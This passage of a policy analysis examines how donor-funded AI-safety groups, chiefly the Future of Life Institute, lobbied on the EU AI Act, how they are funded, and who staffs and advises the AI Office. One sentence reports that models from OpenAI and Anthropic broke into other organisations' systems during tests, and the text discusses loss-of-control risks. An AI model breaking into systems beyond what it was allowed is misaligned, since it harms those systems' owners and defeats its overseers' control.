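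Germany requires registrants to name only donors who give more than 10% of all donations the registrant receives. For FLI in 2025, that meant more than €3.8 million, so the rule would have let a €3 million donor go unnamed. Lightcone's gift leaves at most €40,000 for all other donors together, so FLI had no such donor that year. FLI's July 2023 entry carries a notice that the organisation had refused to provide part of the information. German law allowed registrants to withhold financial details until a reform removed that option in March 2024.

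The German register has one advantage over the EU's in that it records what an organisation wants from a law. In the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), filed that June, FLI gave its aim for the AI Act as the regulation of general-purpose models. The institutions had agreed the Act by then, so the filing records FLI's position rather than a live campaign on the text. FLI later rewrote the item, and in the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025) it asks for the code of practice to require testing by qualified, independent third parties. That item ended in October 2025, three months after the code came out, and the only project FLI now lists is a treaty on autonomous weapons.

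### What the Lightcone Foundation is

Lightcone supplied 99.9% of the donations in FLI's 2025 entry in the German lobbying register. However, Lightcone's tax return for 2022, its first year, suggests that FLI depends less on an outside donor than this share would indicate.

Lightcone is a grant-making charity in Nevada that had no employees that year. Its president was Max Tegmark, its secretary Anthony Aguirre and its treasurer Meia Chita-Tegmark. The same three people are FLI's officers in the German register. The fourth board member was Jaan Tallinn, and the return counts only one of the four as independent. (Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong website and has received many grants from Tallinn, is a different organisation.)

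In 2022 Lightcone received $162,587,667, all of it from related organisations. The fundraising database Kindora lists a grant of exactly that amount from FLI to establish the foundation. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but that must be wrong, since the sum is in the 2022 return. Lightcone still had $147.7 million at the end of 2022, enough to cover the roughly $66 million it gave FLI across 2024 and 2025.

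FLI seems, in effect, to have moved a large reserve into a sister charity and to be drawing it back year by year. This weakens the charge of donor control in FLI's case. FLI's own officers hold three of the four board seats at its main funder, so there is little sign of an outsider who could cut off the money. But this arrangement also means that FLI answers to very few people and does not need to persuade new donors each year that its work is worth funding.

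The money in the reserve probably came from Vitalik Buterin. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile from a conservative American research group that tracks non-profits, puts his gift to FLI at $665.8 million. No other known gift to FLI was large enough to explain the 2022 transfer. If so, the "Lightcone Foundation" in the German register is an American charity passing on a Canadian's money, though Buterin may have had no say in how FLI later spent it.

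Annual declarations can also miss the original donors when a group spends from its reserves. In 2023, the year of the trilogue, FLI received $4.9 million in contributions and spent $16.3 million. It covered most of the difference from savings, and its net assets fell from $11.6 million to $1.2 million. Even a complete list of its 2023 donors would therefore have accounted for less than a third of its spending. The Future Society's entry for that year correctly lists FLI as a contributor, but some or all of that gift may have come from money FLI had received years earlier.

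### Why Britain's register misses in-house advocacy

Britain's register is much narrower. A 2014 law requires people and firms to register as consultant lobbyists only if they are registered for value-added tax and are paid to communicate personally with a minister or permanent secretary (the top civil servant in a department) on behalf of a client. They must name their clients every quarter, but they don't have to disclose fees or donors.

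An organisation that lobbies on its own behalf has no client, so it does not have to register. GovAI's researchers can brief a minister for their institute without registering. The director of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience can also write to the technology secretary about AI without registering, but if the think tank pays a consultancy to send the same letter, the consultancy must list it as a client. The exemption also covers companies that lobby through their own staff, so it does not favour donor-funded groups in particular.

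Much policy advice also goes to people whom the law does not cover. A consultant can lobby a minister's special adviser, or an official below permanent secretary, without having to register. Technical advice on how to test an AI model would often go to officials at that level. Government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, which can show in-house advocacy that the register misses, but these lists do not name the organisations' funders. Even if the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had hired a consultancy with money from Open Philanthropy's £4 million grant, the register would list the think tank as the client without mentioning the donor.

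## Press reports on Brussels groups and AI Office staff

Grant lists and registers record payments, posts and meetings, and journalists have tried to find out what the people behind them believe and whom they know. Politico investigated FLI's new Brussels office in November 2022. In March 2026 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported on the AI Office officials who enforce the rules FLI had lobbied on.

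### Politico on FLI's Brussels office

FLI opened the office in mid-2021, as discussion of the Commission's proposal began, and had a team of three by late 2022. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, directed its European policy work. NEWS.am, a news site that summarised Politico's findings, lists Musk, Tallinn and Buterin among FLI's backers.

Politico reported that FLI's small team had shaped some of the most disputed parts of the Act over the previous year, and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. One example was the ban on manipulative AI. The Commission's draft covered only "subliminal" techniques, which Brakel thought would leave loopholes. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in charge of the text, was pushing for a wider ban. He may have got the idea from FLI, but he could also have heard it elsewhere or noticed the gap himself.

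Kai Zenner, who advised the centre-right MEP Axel Voss on the Act, called FLI's staff pragmatic and said they had legal and technical expertise, though they were sometimes "a bit too worried about technology". Zenner worked on the text, so his account is good evidence that people in Parliament listened to FLI and that it had a decent reputation there, but weaker evidence that FLI changed any clause.

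The criticisms in NEWS.am's summary are vaguer. Some unnamed people feared that FLI's worry about unlikely threats would distract from more pressing problems. Politico also described effective altruism as a controversial ideology popular among technology billionaires and treated FLI's ties to it as a liability. It treated Musk's funding as another liability, because his mass layoffs at Twitter might make lawmakers nervous about talking to FLI. Musk was FLI's most famous donor but not its largest. These criticisms are about reputation, and none involves a donor telling FLI what to ask for.

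Brakel told Politico that plane crashes in which nobody could override the autopilot were present-day failures of AI safety, as was the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on an algorithm trained to maximise engagement. He said the harm might get worse as systems became more powerful.

### What FLI told effective altruists

Ten months earlier, in January 2022, Brakel had described the aim differently. He and his colleague Risto Uuk, then the only EU staff of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, while advertising for a third team member. They said FLI's first priority in Europe was to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". On its AI Act website, by contrast, FLI puts the "beneficial development" of AI first.

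A critic could fairly conclude that FLI chose a softer phrase for legislators and the general public, but it is hard to call this concealment. The website also describes FLI as working to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies", the same words as in the forum post, which was also public. An official who looked up FLI in 2022 would have learned within minutes that it worried about catastrophe.

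Brakel and Uuk wrote in the post that they had also engaged with Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and a few other countries. They considered national capitals important because France then chaired the Council, with Czechia and Sweden next in line. A meeting at a ministry in Stockholm or Tallinn would not normally appear in the EU register.

Uuk's career also shows how small the professional world around the Act was. Before joining FLI, he had done research for the Commission on trustworthy AI and supported work on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity. These roles link the Commission to groups worried about extinction, but they don't show anything improper.

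### MLex on the AI Office's safety unit

By 2026, the debate had shifted from lobbyists to regulators. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. The article, which MLex labels as comment, presents the movement as a rival to an "AI ethics" tradition based on human rights. Bertuzzi argued that the movement's catastrophe-focused agenda is increasingly influential and could affect how the Commission regulates AI companies.

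Only the opening of the article is public. It does not name the officials, give their number or define a link, though the part for subscribers may. The definition matters because a link to effective altruism could mean that an official used to live on a grant from Open Philanthropy and might hope for another after leaving the Commission. It could also mean that an official went to a student discussion group ten years ago and has no obligation to the donors.

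The Commission does not appear to have replied in public, and any comment it gave MLex is behind the paywall. The nearest thing to an official description of the unit is an answer that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave to the Polish MEP Piotr Müller before the new enforcement powers began in August 2026. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen put the office's staff at more than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit, and said most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Müller had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, so Virkkunen was not addressing anyone's beliefs. A cybersecurity specialist can also be an effective altruist, but her answer is evidence against the idea that the unit is a group of campaigners without relevant skills.

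The figures also help in judging the word "many". If ten officials had links, they would make up about a quarter of the safety unit but only 7% of the whole office, which includes people with quite different jobs. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including one for robotics and one for health. But the safety unit enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a small group there could matter more than its share of the office suggests.

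### Who the unit has hired

A few names are public. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, identifies the unit's first staff member as Jan Brauner, who came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AI Security Institute. Three people are too few to characterise a unit of 40, and their former employers do not reveal what they believe. (Transformer discloses that FLI is a donor to its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, so some of the press that covers this field also takes money from a party to the dispute.)

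The AI Office's safety unit had no head for its first year and a half. The Commission then chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but Tech Policy Press reported in April 2026 that the post was still empty.

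Donor-funded groups had pressed the Commission to look outside its own staff for the adviser. About three months after the office opened, the Centre for Future Generations published *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, an article by two of its staff, Petropoulos and Reddel. They argued that the adviser would strongly influence hiring, and that the Commission should invite world-class scientists to apply because it probably did not already have a suitable one. The post stayed vacant for a long time, which would be odd if the network firmly controlled the office, since the network considered the post so important.

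Groups with safety-focused donors have also asked for a bigger office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, the Swiss think tank that Tallinn has funded, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk told Transformer that the slow hiring was concerning. Voss, whom no one accuses of belonging to the movement, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units. Anyone who wants the law enforced could want more staff, so the request is weak evidence of which risks those staff would work on.

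The effective altruism movement has encouraged its members to apply for jobs at the AI Office. 80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office*, a page on the job board of a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, lists the office among employers whose roles could be especially promising for "helping AGI go well". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Before the office opened, people on the Effective Altruism Forum urged readers to plan for jobs there and suggested taking the EU's recruitment tests early. This is good evidence that effective altruists wanted the jobs, but it does not show how many got them, or whether those who did were better or worse qualified than the other candidates.

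The staff list has also changed since MLex's article. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission announced on 31 July 2026 that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even an exact March count of officials with links would therefore be out of date.

### Who won the AI Office's contracts

The AI Office also buys expertise. In 2025 it put out a €9,080,000 tender for help in assessing general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described the tender that spring. Five of the six lots each cover one type of risk, and the sixth pays for software to test AI agents.

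| Lot | Budget |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Cyber offence | €2 million |
| Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

The first three lots account for 70% of the €8 million set aside for specific risks. This fits Bertuzzi's claim that the office's work gives heavy weight to catastrophic risks, although many people who aren't concerned about extinction also worry about cyberattacks. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon may also cost more than testing it for bias. The tender is a poor guide to how the EU divides its attention overall, because national authorities will enforce most of the Act's high-risk rules, which cover discrimination in hiring, credit and education.

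The winners include several groups from the safety field. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical research on AI safety, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the work on weapons risks for three years. Its partners are SaferAI and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and its subcontractors include GovAI. SaferAI and GovAI are both grantees of safety-focused donors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

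The Commission hired three groups to work on loss of control: METR, a Californian non-profit that studies whether AI could cause catastrophic harm; the American testing company EquiStamp; and the research group Epoch AI. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'*, which found the contracts in procurement records, quotes METR's head, Beth Barnes, as saying on a podcast that an AI catastrophe might be the most likely cause of death over the next few years for someone young and healthy. The Commission is therefore paying people to measure a danger that at least one of them already considers very large. But specialists in most fields think their subject is important. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, so it has ties to industry too.

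The lot covering discrimination and similar risks went to a different group of bidders. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) lists the consultancy's partners as the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, two other firms and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice. Each lot seems to have gone to specialists in its subject, as would happen in an ordinary tender.

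Contractors could have real influence through the details of this work. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asks them to run workshops with the AI Office that produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, and to build tests that only the Commission can use. If a contractor proposes a low threshold for dangerous knowledge of biology, more models will cross it and more companies may face demands for safeguards. The Commission still takes the legal decisions, but officials who lack the contractor's expertise may find its proposals hard to challenge. Publishing the thresholds and the reasons for them would let outsiders check them, though some details of weapons tests have to stay secret.

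In the summer of 2025, people on the movement's forums complained that safety groups rarely bid for EU tenders and that the usual consultancies won by default. Some groups then bid for these contracts and won. Their donors may have helped indirectly, since years of general support gave GovAI and SaferAI the staff and track record that a bidder needs.

### The scientific panel

Outside experts also advise the office. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 people for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them are academics. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge professor who had helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants in 2025, as chair. They nominated Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, as vice-chair. Mantas Mazeika, a research scientist at the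 Center for AI Safety (CAIS), was also appointed to the panel, according to CAIS's *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). CAIS is the American non-profit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

Both of the panel's top posts therefore went to people with documented ties to safety-focused donors or their grantees. This is the clearest public evidence of the network's standing in EU enforcement, stronger than anything in the open part of MLex's article. But the panel's members made the nominations. Most of them come from universities, and they may simply have wanted leaders who knew both the science and Brussels.

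Clusters also appear around institutions that nobody suspects of an agenda. ELLIS (2026) announced that ten of the 60 belong to its European network of machine-learning researchers. The University of Cambridge says the 60 include three current and two former members of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In a field this small, a search for links to almost any well-known institution will find some.

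The panel is much easier to check than the safety unit. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that members may not take instructions from anyone and must each publish a declaration of interests. The European Commission has posted these declarations with the members' biographies. During their term, members may not work for or have a contract with a company that provides AI systems or models. No such ban covers people paid by a donor-funded non-profit, so the safeguard for them is disclosure.

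In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss of control and on AI systems that improve themselves. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Any competent panel would have wanted to discuss those incidents, though a critic might see the chair's interests in the agenda. The incidents cannot explain the 2025 tender, in which one lot already covered loss of control.

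### What can be inferred from a shared network

Suppose 200 EU citizens can test advanced models and would consider moving to Brussels, and half of them have some tie to effective altruism. A recruiter who ignored those ties and hired 40 of them would end up with about 20 who had one. A journalist could then truthfully report that many officials had links, even though nobody had been favoured. Detecting favouritism would require comparing the people hired with those who applied, and the Commission does not publish that comparison.

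The true numbers are unknown, but the pool of candidates is certainly small. AI Office staff must be EU citizens, and Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that very few AI specialists have European nationality. Pay narrows the pool further, since recent posts offered roughly $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn millions. People who accept such a pay cut probably care a lot about the work, and many of those who care most about advanced AI have encountered effective altruism. Even if 35 of the 40 had ties to the movement, self-selection might explain it.

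A link to Coefficient Giving also does not mean that officials take instructions from it, since it does not pay their salaries and cannot dismiss them. The EU's ethics rules are better suited to financial interests than to beliefs. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* quotes a campaigner who alleges that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. An official can sell shares or withdraw from decisions that affect their value. There is no similar remedy for believing that AI might kill everyone, and it would be alarming if a regulator screened its staff for such opinions.

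Officials' beliefs can still shape enforcement without any instruction. An official who thinks loss of control is the gravest danger may test for it first and leave a complaint about discrimination until later. The Commission's list of systemic risks, which McNeil quotes, includes threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the unit could not openly drop fundamental rights, but it could spend less time on them. Evidence for this would have to come from the unit's decisions, such as which models it examined, which risks it tested for and which complaints it set aside. Full enforcement began only in August 2026, so there is little to examine yet.

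Critics have a better argument about how the pool of candidates formed. Donors paid for fellowships, such as those of the Talos Network and Training for Good, and for institutes where researchers could build a career on AI risk. If those programmes supplied a large share of the qualified candidates, donors influenced who worked in the unit even if every recruiter was impartial. The size of that influence depends on who would have taken the jobs without their funding. Some of the same people might have applied anyway, and the office might have hired more staff from AI companies or left more posts empty.

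## What grantees asked for and what the AI Act says

A more direct test of influence is to compare what the groups asked for in their own papers with later drafts and the final law. The general-purpose AI rules suit this test because the first draft barely covered the subject and FLI published detailed requests at several stages. The only records of The Future Society's calls with commissioners' staff in late 2023 are subject lines, so most of the comparison uses FLI's requests.

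### Council drafts before ChatGPT

The Commission's 2021 proposal attached most duties to a system's "intended purpose". A program built to screen job applicants had a high-risk purpose, so its developer would have to meet the high-risk rules. A language model that could screen applicants, summarise contracts and write poems had no single purpose, so the duties would fall on a company that adapted it for recruitment, not on its developer. FLI warned in Wired magazine in 2021 that this gap would let "increasingly transformative technologies" avoid scrutiny.

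The first Council text to name general-purpose AI was meant to exclude it from the AI Act. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, added the text as Article 52a in November 2021. *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a note on the draft by the think tank Open Future, explains that such systems would fall outside the law unless someone used them in a high-risk application. The article made an implied exemption explicit and gave other member states a clause to amend.

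At a European Parliament hearing on the Act on 21 March 2022, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, asked for general-purpose systems to meet Article 15 of the draft, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reports that several other speakers also wanted these systems covered. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, compared them to chemicals, whose makers are liable even when they don't know how a buyer will use the product. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it made sense to test a model once at its source rather than at many smaller European firms. The MEP Dragoș Tudorache wanted as few exclusions as possible.

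Russell had ties to the donors. Open Philanthropy had funded his research centre, and he was an adviser to FLI. The newsletter also exaggerates the agreement. It reports that Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of rights-based groups, "concurred", but it quotes her on a different proposal, that organisations using high-risk AI should assess its effect on fundamental rights before each use.

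FLI put its requests into legal language that May. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposes four new provisions:

- a definition of general-purpose AI;
- duties for its developers, including full compliance with Article 15 and an assessment of foreseeable misuse;
- an assessment before release involving a "notified body", an outside organisation that a government has authorised to check products;
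- a rule that the original developer normally counts as the responsible provider.

The paper's arguments are mostly about present harms and fairness to small European companies. It mentions a model's anti-Muslim bias and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide, but not extinction.

On 13 May, France, which had taken over the Council chair, circulated a text that deleted Article 52a and applied the law to general-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk systems (Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022). Developers of these systems would have to manage risks and meet the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity standards Tegmark had asked for. FLI reported this under the headline "France backs major FLI position". It had held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants just before (Jones, *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, 2022).

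This is the best case for FLI's influence on the Act. It came six months before ChatGPT, when few people were following the subject, and FLI had been in contact with French officials. But the workshop was for the Parliament, and the text came from the Council. According to FLI's own paper, several member states had already commented on Article 52a, and Parliament committees had suggested their own changes. The paper also credits ALLAI with the argument about small firms and notes that the MEP Axel Voss had proposed a version of its first recommendation.

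The similar wording also does not show that France copied FLI. FLI's definition covers systems that perform "generally applicable functions such as image/speech recognition", and the French text uses almost the same phrase. But FLI had borrowed the phrase, along with most of the examples that follow it in its version, from the Council's Slovenian draft of November 2021. The article numbers match because FLI knew that France was thinking of moving the clause to Article 4a.

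The Council softened the French approach before adopting its position in December 2022. Some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would adapt them later through implementing acts, which are detailed rules made under a law (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*). Developers could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) attributes the delay to heavy lobbying by large technology companies, which wanted responsibility to fall on the businesses using their models. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has a reason to stress the companies' success.

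### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week before the Council adopted its position. The Council had therefore largely settled its clauses on general-purpose AI before the public had heard of ChatGPT, but the release changed the politics of the issue. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators, and describe Parliament's June 2023 position as the first draft to take full account of them.

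In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it, published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023) with researchers from Mozilla, the Distributed AI Research Institute and other organisations. Their concerns were quite different from FLI's. More than 50 people and institutions signed the paper, and its lead authors included Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of effective altruism's focus on existential risk.

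The brief argued that general-purpose models had already caused harm and that the companies building them should be responsible for their data and design choices. It said a standard legal disclaimer should not let a developer pass that responsibility to its customers. It also asked for a definition that covered more than chatbots, and recommended the Council's definition. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk* quotes the foundation's president, Mark Surman, as saying people should focus on regulation "rather than being distracted by hype".

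FLI wanted almost all of this too, so if lawmakers adopted it, it's hard to say which side persuaded them. The two sides differed more on testing. FLI wanted accredited outsiders to certify a model before release, using a range of benchmarks, while the AI Now Institute warned that writing narrow methods into law might turn testing into a box-ticking exercise.

Sarah Myers West, who helped lead the brief, told NBC Washington that the attention to generative AI had given the exemption "greater visibility" (*Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*). Her remark is more believable than a claim of victory would be, because she is a campaigner giving part of the credit to events.

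Parliament's text of June 2023 put specific duties on providers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt, and proposed an AI Office. FLI responded in July with proposed changes for the trilogue. In *FLI Position Paper* (2023), Brakel and Uuk praised much of both institutions' texts but opposed a separate legal class for foundation models. They argued that if only some general-purpose systems carried the extra duties, a provider might keep its model out of the stricter class by stopping European firms from building on it.

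Brakel and Uuk also asked for measures that went beyond either text. They wanted providers to run "know your customer" checks, like those banks run, to find out how businesses were using a model and cut off dangerous uses. They again called for outside assessment, and they asked for vetted researchers to have access to advanced models. Their paper discusses extreme risks more openly than the 2022 one, including chemical and biological weapons and models that act on long-term plans. It also covers discrimination, disinformation and threats to democracy.

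The Future Society instead favoured a tiered structure in autumn 2023, with the heaviest duties for the most capable models. Two groups that shared donors were therefore asking for partly incompatible things, so one of them was likely to look successful whichever design the negotiators chose.

### Opposition from France, Germany and Italy

By that autumn Spain held the Council presidency. It and Parliament supported stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models, but the talks stalled on 10 November when Germany, France and Italy refused to accept the rules (Bareis, 2023). The three governments preferred codes of conduct. They still opposed the Spanish approach when ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

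France had now moved a long way from the text it circulated in May 2022. This was partly because France was chairing the Council in 2022 and acting as a broker, so the text was never simply its national position. French industry had also changed. In 2022 nearly all the leading general-purpose models were American or Chinese, and rules for their developers would have protected French companies that bought from them. After Mistral was founded in Paris in April 2023, France also had a developer to protect.

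*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that President Macron lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral. Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, advised Mistral and held shares in it. In Germany, the founder of the start-up Aleph Alpha met the entire government at a cabinet retreat in August 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Officials from the three countries met technology companies at a summit that October. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, afterwards called for "innovation-friendly" rules.

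The final meeting lasted about 36 hours and ended on 8 December with binding duties still in the text. The Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also prepare technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on their models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The law presumes systemic risk once training uses more than 10^25 computing operations, a level very few models had reached in 2023.

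Open-source developers won a partial exemption. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, would have exempted openly published models from most duties. The Act kept a version of this, under which such models don't need the technical documentation unless they pose systemic risk.

Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, tries to explain why the rules became weaker. The method is process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step to find out what caused each change. Wang uses drafts, official statements, company papers, lobbying records and press reports to divide the process into three periods:

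| Period | What happened to the text |
|---|---|
| June to December 2022 | Institutions explored ways to cover general-purpose AI and reached limited compromises |
| December 2022 to June 2023 | Lobbying peaked, but the text became stricter |
| June to December 2023 | European start-ups entered the debate and the text became weaker |

Large American companies lobbied hard in the second period but did not get what they wanted. Wang therefore gives much of the credit for the later concessions to European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had better access to their own governments and appealed to the EU's wish for technological independence.

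The comparison over time makes this argument more persuasive than a single match between a request and a clause would. But Mistral, like FLI, was not alone in its requests. American companies also wanted lighter rules, and LAION, a German non-profit, had lobbied for open source. Wang also goes too far in describing the final rules for most models as encouragement to self-regulate, because the duties on copyright and training data are binding.

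The same comparison over time weakens the case for crediting FLI with the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. FLI asked for strict rules throughout, while the text became stricter and then weaker, so FLI's steady pressure can't by itself explain both changes. That pressure may still have mattered in December, when the issue was whether binding duties would survive at all. If FLI or The Future Society helped a few officials hold firm, they would have affected the outcome without adding any new wording to the text.

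### Requests compared with the final Act

The table compares FLI's main requests from 2022 and 2023 with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| FLI's request | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bring general-purpose AI into the law | Articles 51 to 56 cover general-purpose models | Match |
| Put the duties in the Act itself | Articles 53 and 55 contain them, with details left to a code of practice | Match |
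| Ban more than "subliminal" manipulation | Article 5 adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Match |
| Apply Article 15 to general-purpose systems | Article 15 covers high-risk systems; Article 55 requires cybersecurity for models with systemic risk | Partial match |
| Avoid separate classes with different duties | No separate class for foundation models, but extra duties for systemic risk | Partial match |
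| Stop developers escaping by excluding high-risk uses | Duties on models apply regardless; Article 25 keeps a narrower exception for systems | Partial match |
| Count harm to "society as a whole" when classifying high-risk systems | The phrase is in the definition of systemic risk, but not in the high-risk test | Partial match |
| Create an independent AI agency | Article 64 provides for an AI Office inside the Commission | Partial match |
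| Require outside assessment before release | Providers may evaluate their own models | Failure |
| Require "know your customer" checks | No such duty | Failure |
| Give vetted researchers access to models | No general right of access | Failure |

The totals of three matches, five partial matches and three failures depend on how one divides the requests. FLI's 2022 paper lists six duties for developers, and giving each its own row would change the totals. Some results also changed as the Act was revised. Tegmark's request on Article 15 was close to a full match in the French text of May 2022, but the negotiators replaced that approach in December 2023.

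Nearly every July 2023 request that succeeded, even partly, already had support in either the Council's or Parliament's text. The AI Office was in Parliament's text, for example, and the Council had avoided a separate class for foundation models. The requests for outside assessment, customer checks and researcher access went beyond both texts, and all failed. The phrase "society as a whole" is a small exception, though FLI took the underlying idea from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. By then FLI seems to have been more successful at supporting ideas already in the drafts than at adding its own.

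The Act's ban on manipulation matches what grantees asked for, but Tudorache was already pushing for a wider ban when Brakel criticised the Commission's draft. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets out the three institutions' texts side by side, and Parliament's version contains the wording on manipulative and deceptive techniques that ended up in the law.

Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles, is the part of the Act closest to the safety movement's vocabulary. It mentions models that copy themselves, problems in keeping AI under human control, and help with making weapons. The immediate source was probably the G7, because the recital attributes these concerns to "international approaches" and the code of conduct that the G7 governments had issued in October 2023 contains a very similar list. How the ideas got into the G7 code remains an open question,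 and a critic could reasonably see the effect of years of donor-funded research in the recital. Recital 110 also covers discrimination and disinformation, so it is not limited to catastrophic risk.

### Why a match is weak evidence

A match between a group's request and the Act is stronger evidence of influence when the clause was unlikely to pass without that group, so a rare request is a much better test than a popular one. To use invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that FLI influenced a clause. If the clause had a 90% chance of passing with FLI's influence and an 80% chance without it, its appearance in the law raises the probability of influence only to 53% (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.8). If it had a 50% chance with FLI's influence but only 5% without, its appearance raises the probability to 91%.

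By 2023, it was common to ask that the AI Act cover general-purpose AI. AI Now, Mozilla and their co-signatories wanted this, Parliament was working on it, and ChatGPT had made it hard to ignore. Requests for outside assessment before release were less common, and they failed. A failure should lower the estimated probability of influence too, though by less. In the second example, it would fall from 50% to 34%.

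Groups also adjust what they ask for. FLI wrote its 2023 definition by combining the Council's and Parliament's texts, so it was almost certain to resemble the final law to some extent. A group that asks only for things that are about to happen can get everything it asks for without influencing the law. A group may also ask for more than it expects to get so that a compromise looks moderate, in which case getting part of what it asked for could be a real success.

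Claims of credit need similar caution. A newsletter headline about France backing FLI's position makes the group's work look worthwhile to supporters and future staff. FLI had less need than most groups to impress donors because it was funded largely from its own reserves, but it still had a reputation to build. Critics who want to show that a foreign ideology captured the law also have a reason to accept such headlines without checking them.

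Academic work has so far done little to separate the effect of donor-funded groups from that of everyone else. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) uses data from the public consultation on the Act to compare the preferences of companies, campaigners and others, but does not show whether they got what they wanted. *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2025) uses process tracing, as Wang does, but applies it to why protection for fundamental rights rose and fell between drafts. A similar study of FLI and The Future Society would need interviews with the people who wrote the clauses, and ideally the emails and draft amendments they received. Those could show whether an official first met an idea in a grantee's paper, or had already decided on it and used the paper as support.

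### Independent testing in the code of practice

FLI's German register entry shows that it repeated its failed request for outside assessment during work on the code of practice. The July 2025 code met much of that request. Signatories that provide models with systemic risk must have independent outsiders evaluate those models. The main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the provider has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

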